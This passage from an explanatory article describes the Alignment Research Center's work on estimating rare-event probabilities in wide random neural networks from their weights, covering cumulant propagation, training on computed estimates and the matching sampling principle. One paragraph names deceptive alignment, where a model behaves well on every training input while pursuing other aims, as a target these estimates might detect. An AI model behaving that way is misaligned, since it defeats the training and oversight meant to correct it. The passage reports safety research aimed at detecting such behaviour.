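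Much of the gain comes from the third cumulant. For a variable of variance one, the leading correction to the probability of exceeding t is $\tfrac16\kappa_3\,(t^2-1)\,p(t)$, where p is the Gaussian density. At t = 3, a third cumulant of 0.05 raises the probability by 22 per cent. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled preactivations leaves out this effect. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but cumulant propagation computed it more accurately.

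### From random to trained networks

Rare events are also the reason for the project. A dangerous situation that occurs once in a billion inputs may never appear in a model's sampled training data, in which case training does not correct the model's behaviour there. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proposes training on an estimate computed from the weights, which could account for the danger without an example of it. The Center hopes such estimates will eventually reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well on every training input while pursuing other aims.

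Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small scale, fitting a ReLU network of width 8 to a random one of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They combined the two networks side by side into one, propagated its mean and covariance (K = 2), and used these to estimate the mean squared difference between the outputs. Since every step is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce this estimate directly. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with 36 samples per step. One likely reason is that the guarantees apply to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the error in the computed estimate is systematic and can accumulate.

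Training selects weights that work together, which can make particular high-order cumulants large. An algorithm that keeps only low orders would miss them. The Center plans to give the algorithm extra information about which cumulants matter and update it at each training step. Another idea is to treat the weights as a structured part plus a random part. The Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. Real data are also a problem because the algorithm starts from the cumulants of a known input distribution, while most training data come only as examples.

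The larger claim behind the plan is the matching sampling principle, which the Center set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It holds that for any computation on random inputs, some method that reasons from the computation's structure estimates the average at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues add that the method may need access to the training history. Their theorems prove a case of the principle for wide random networks of fixed depth, but the general principle remains a conjecture.

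The Center also tested a stronger version of the principle, in which the method must beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the general claim with a counterexample. This rules out a guaranteed speedup, but the original principle requires only a method that does as well as sampling.
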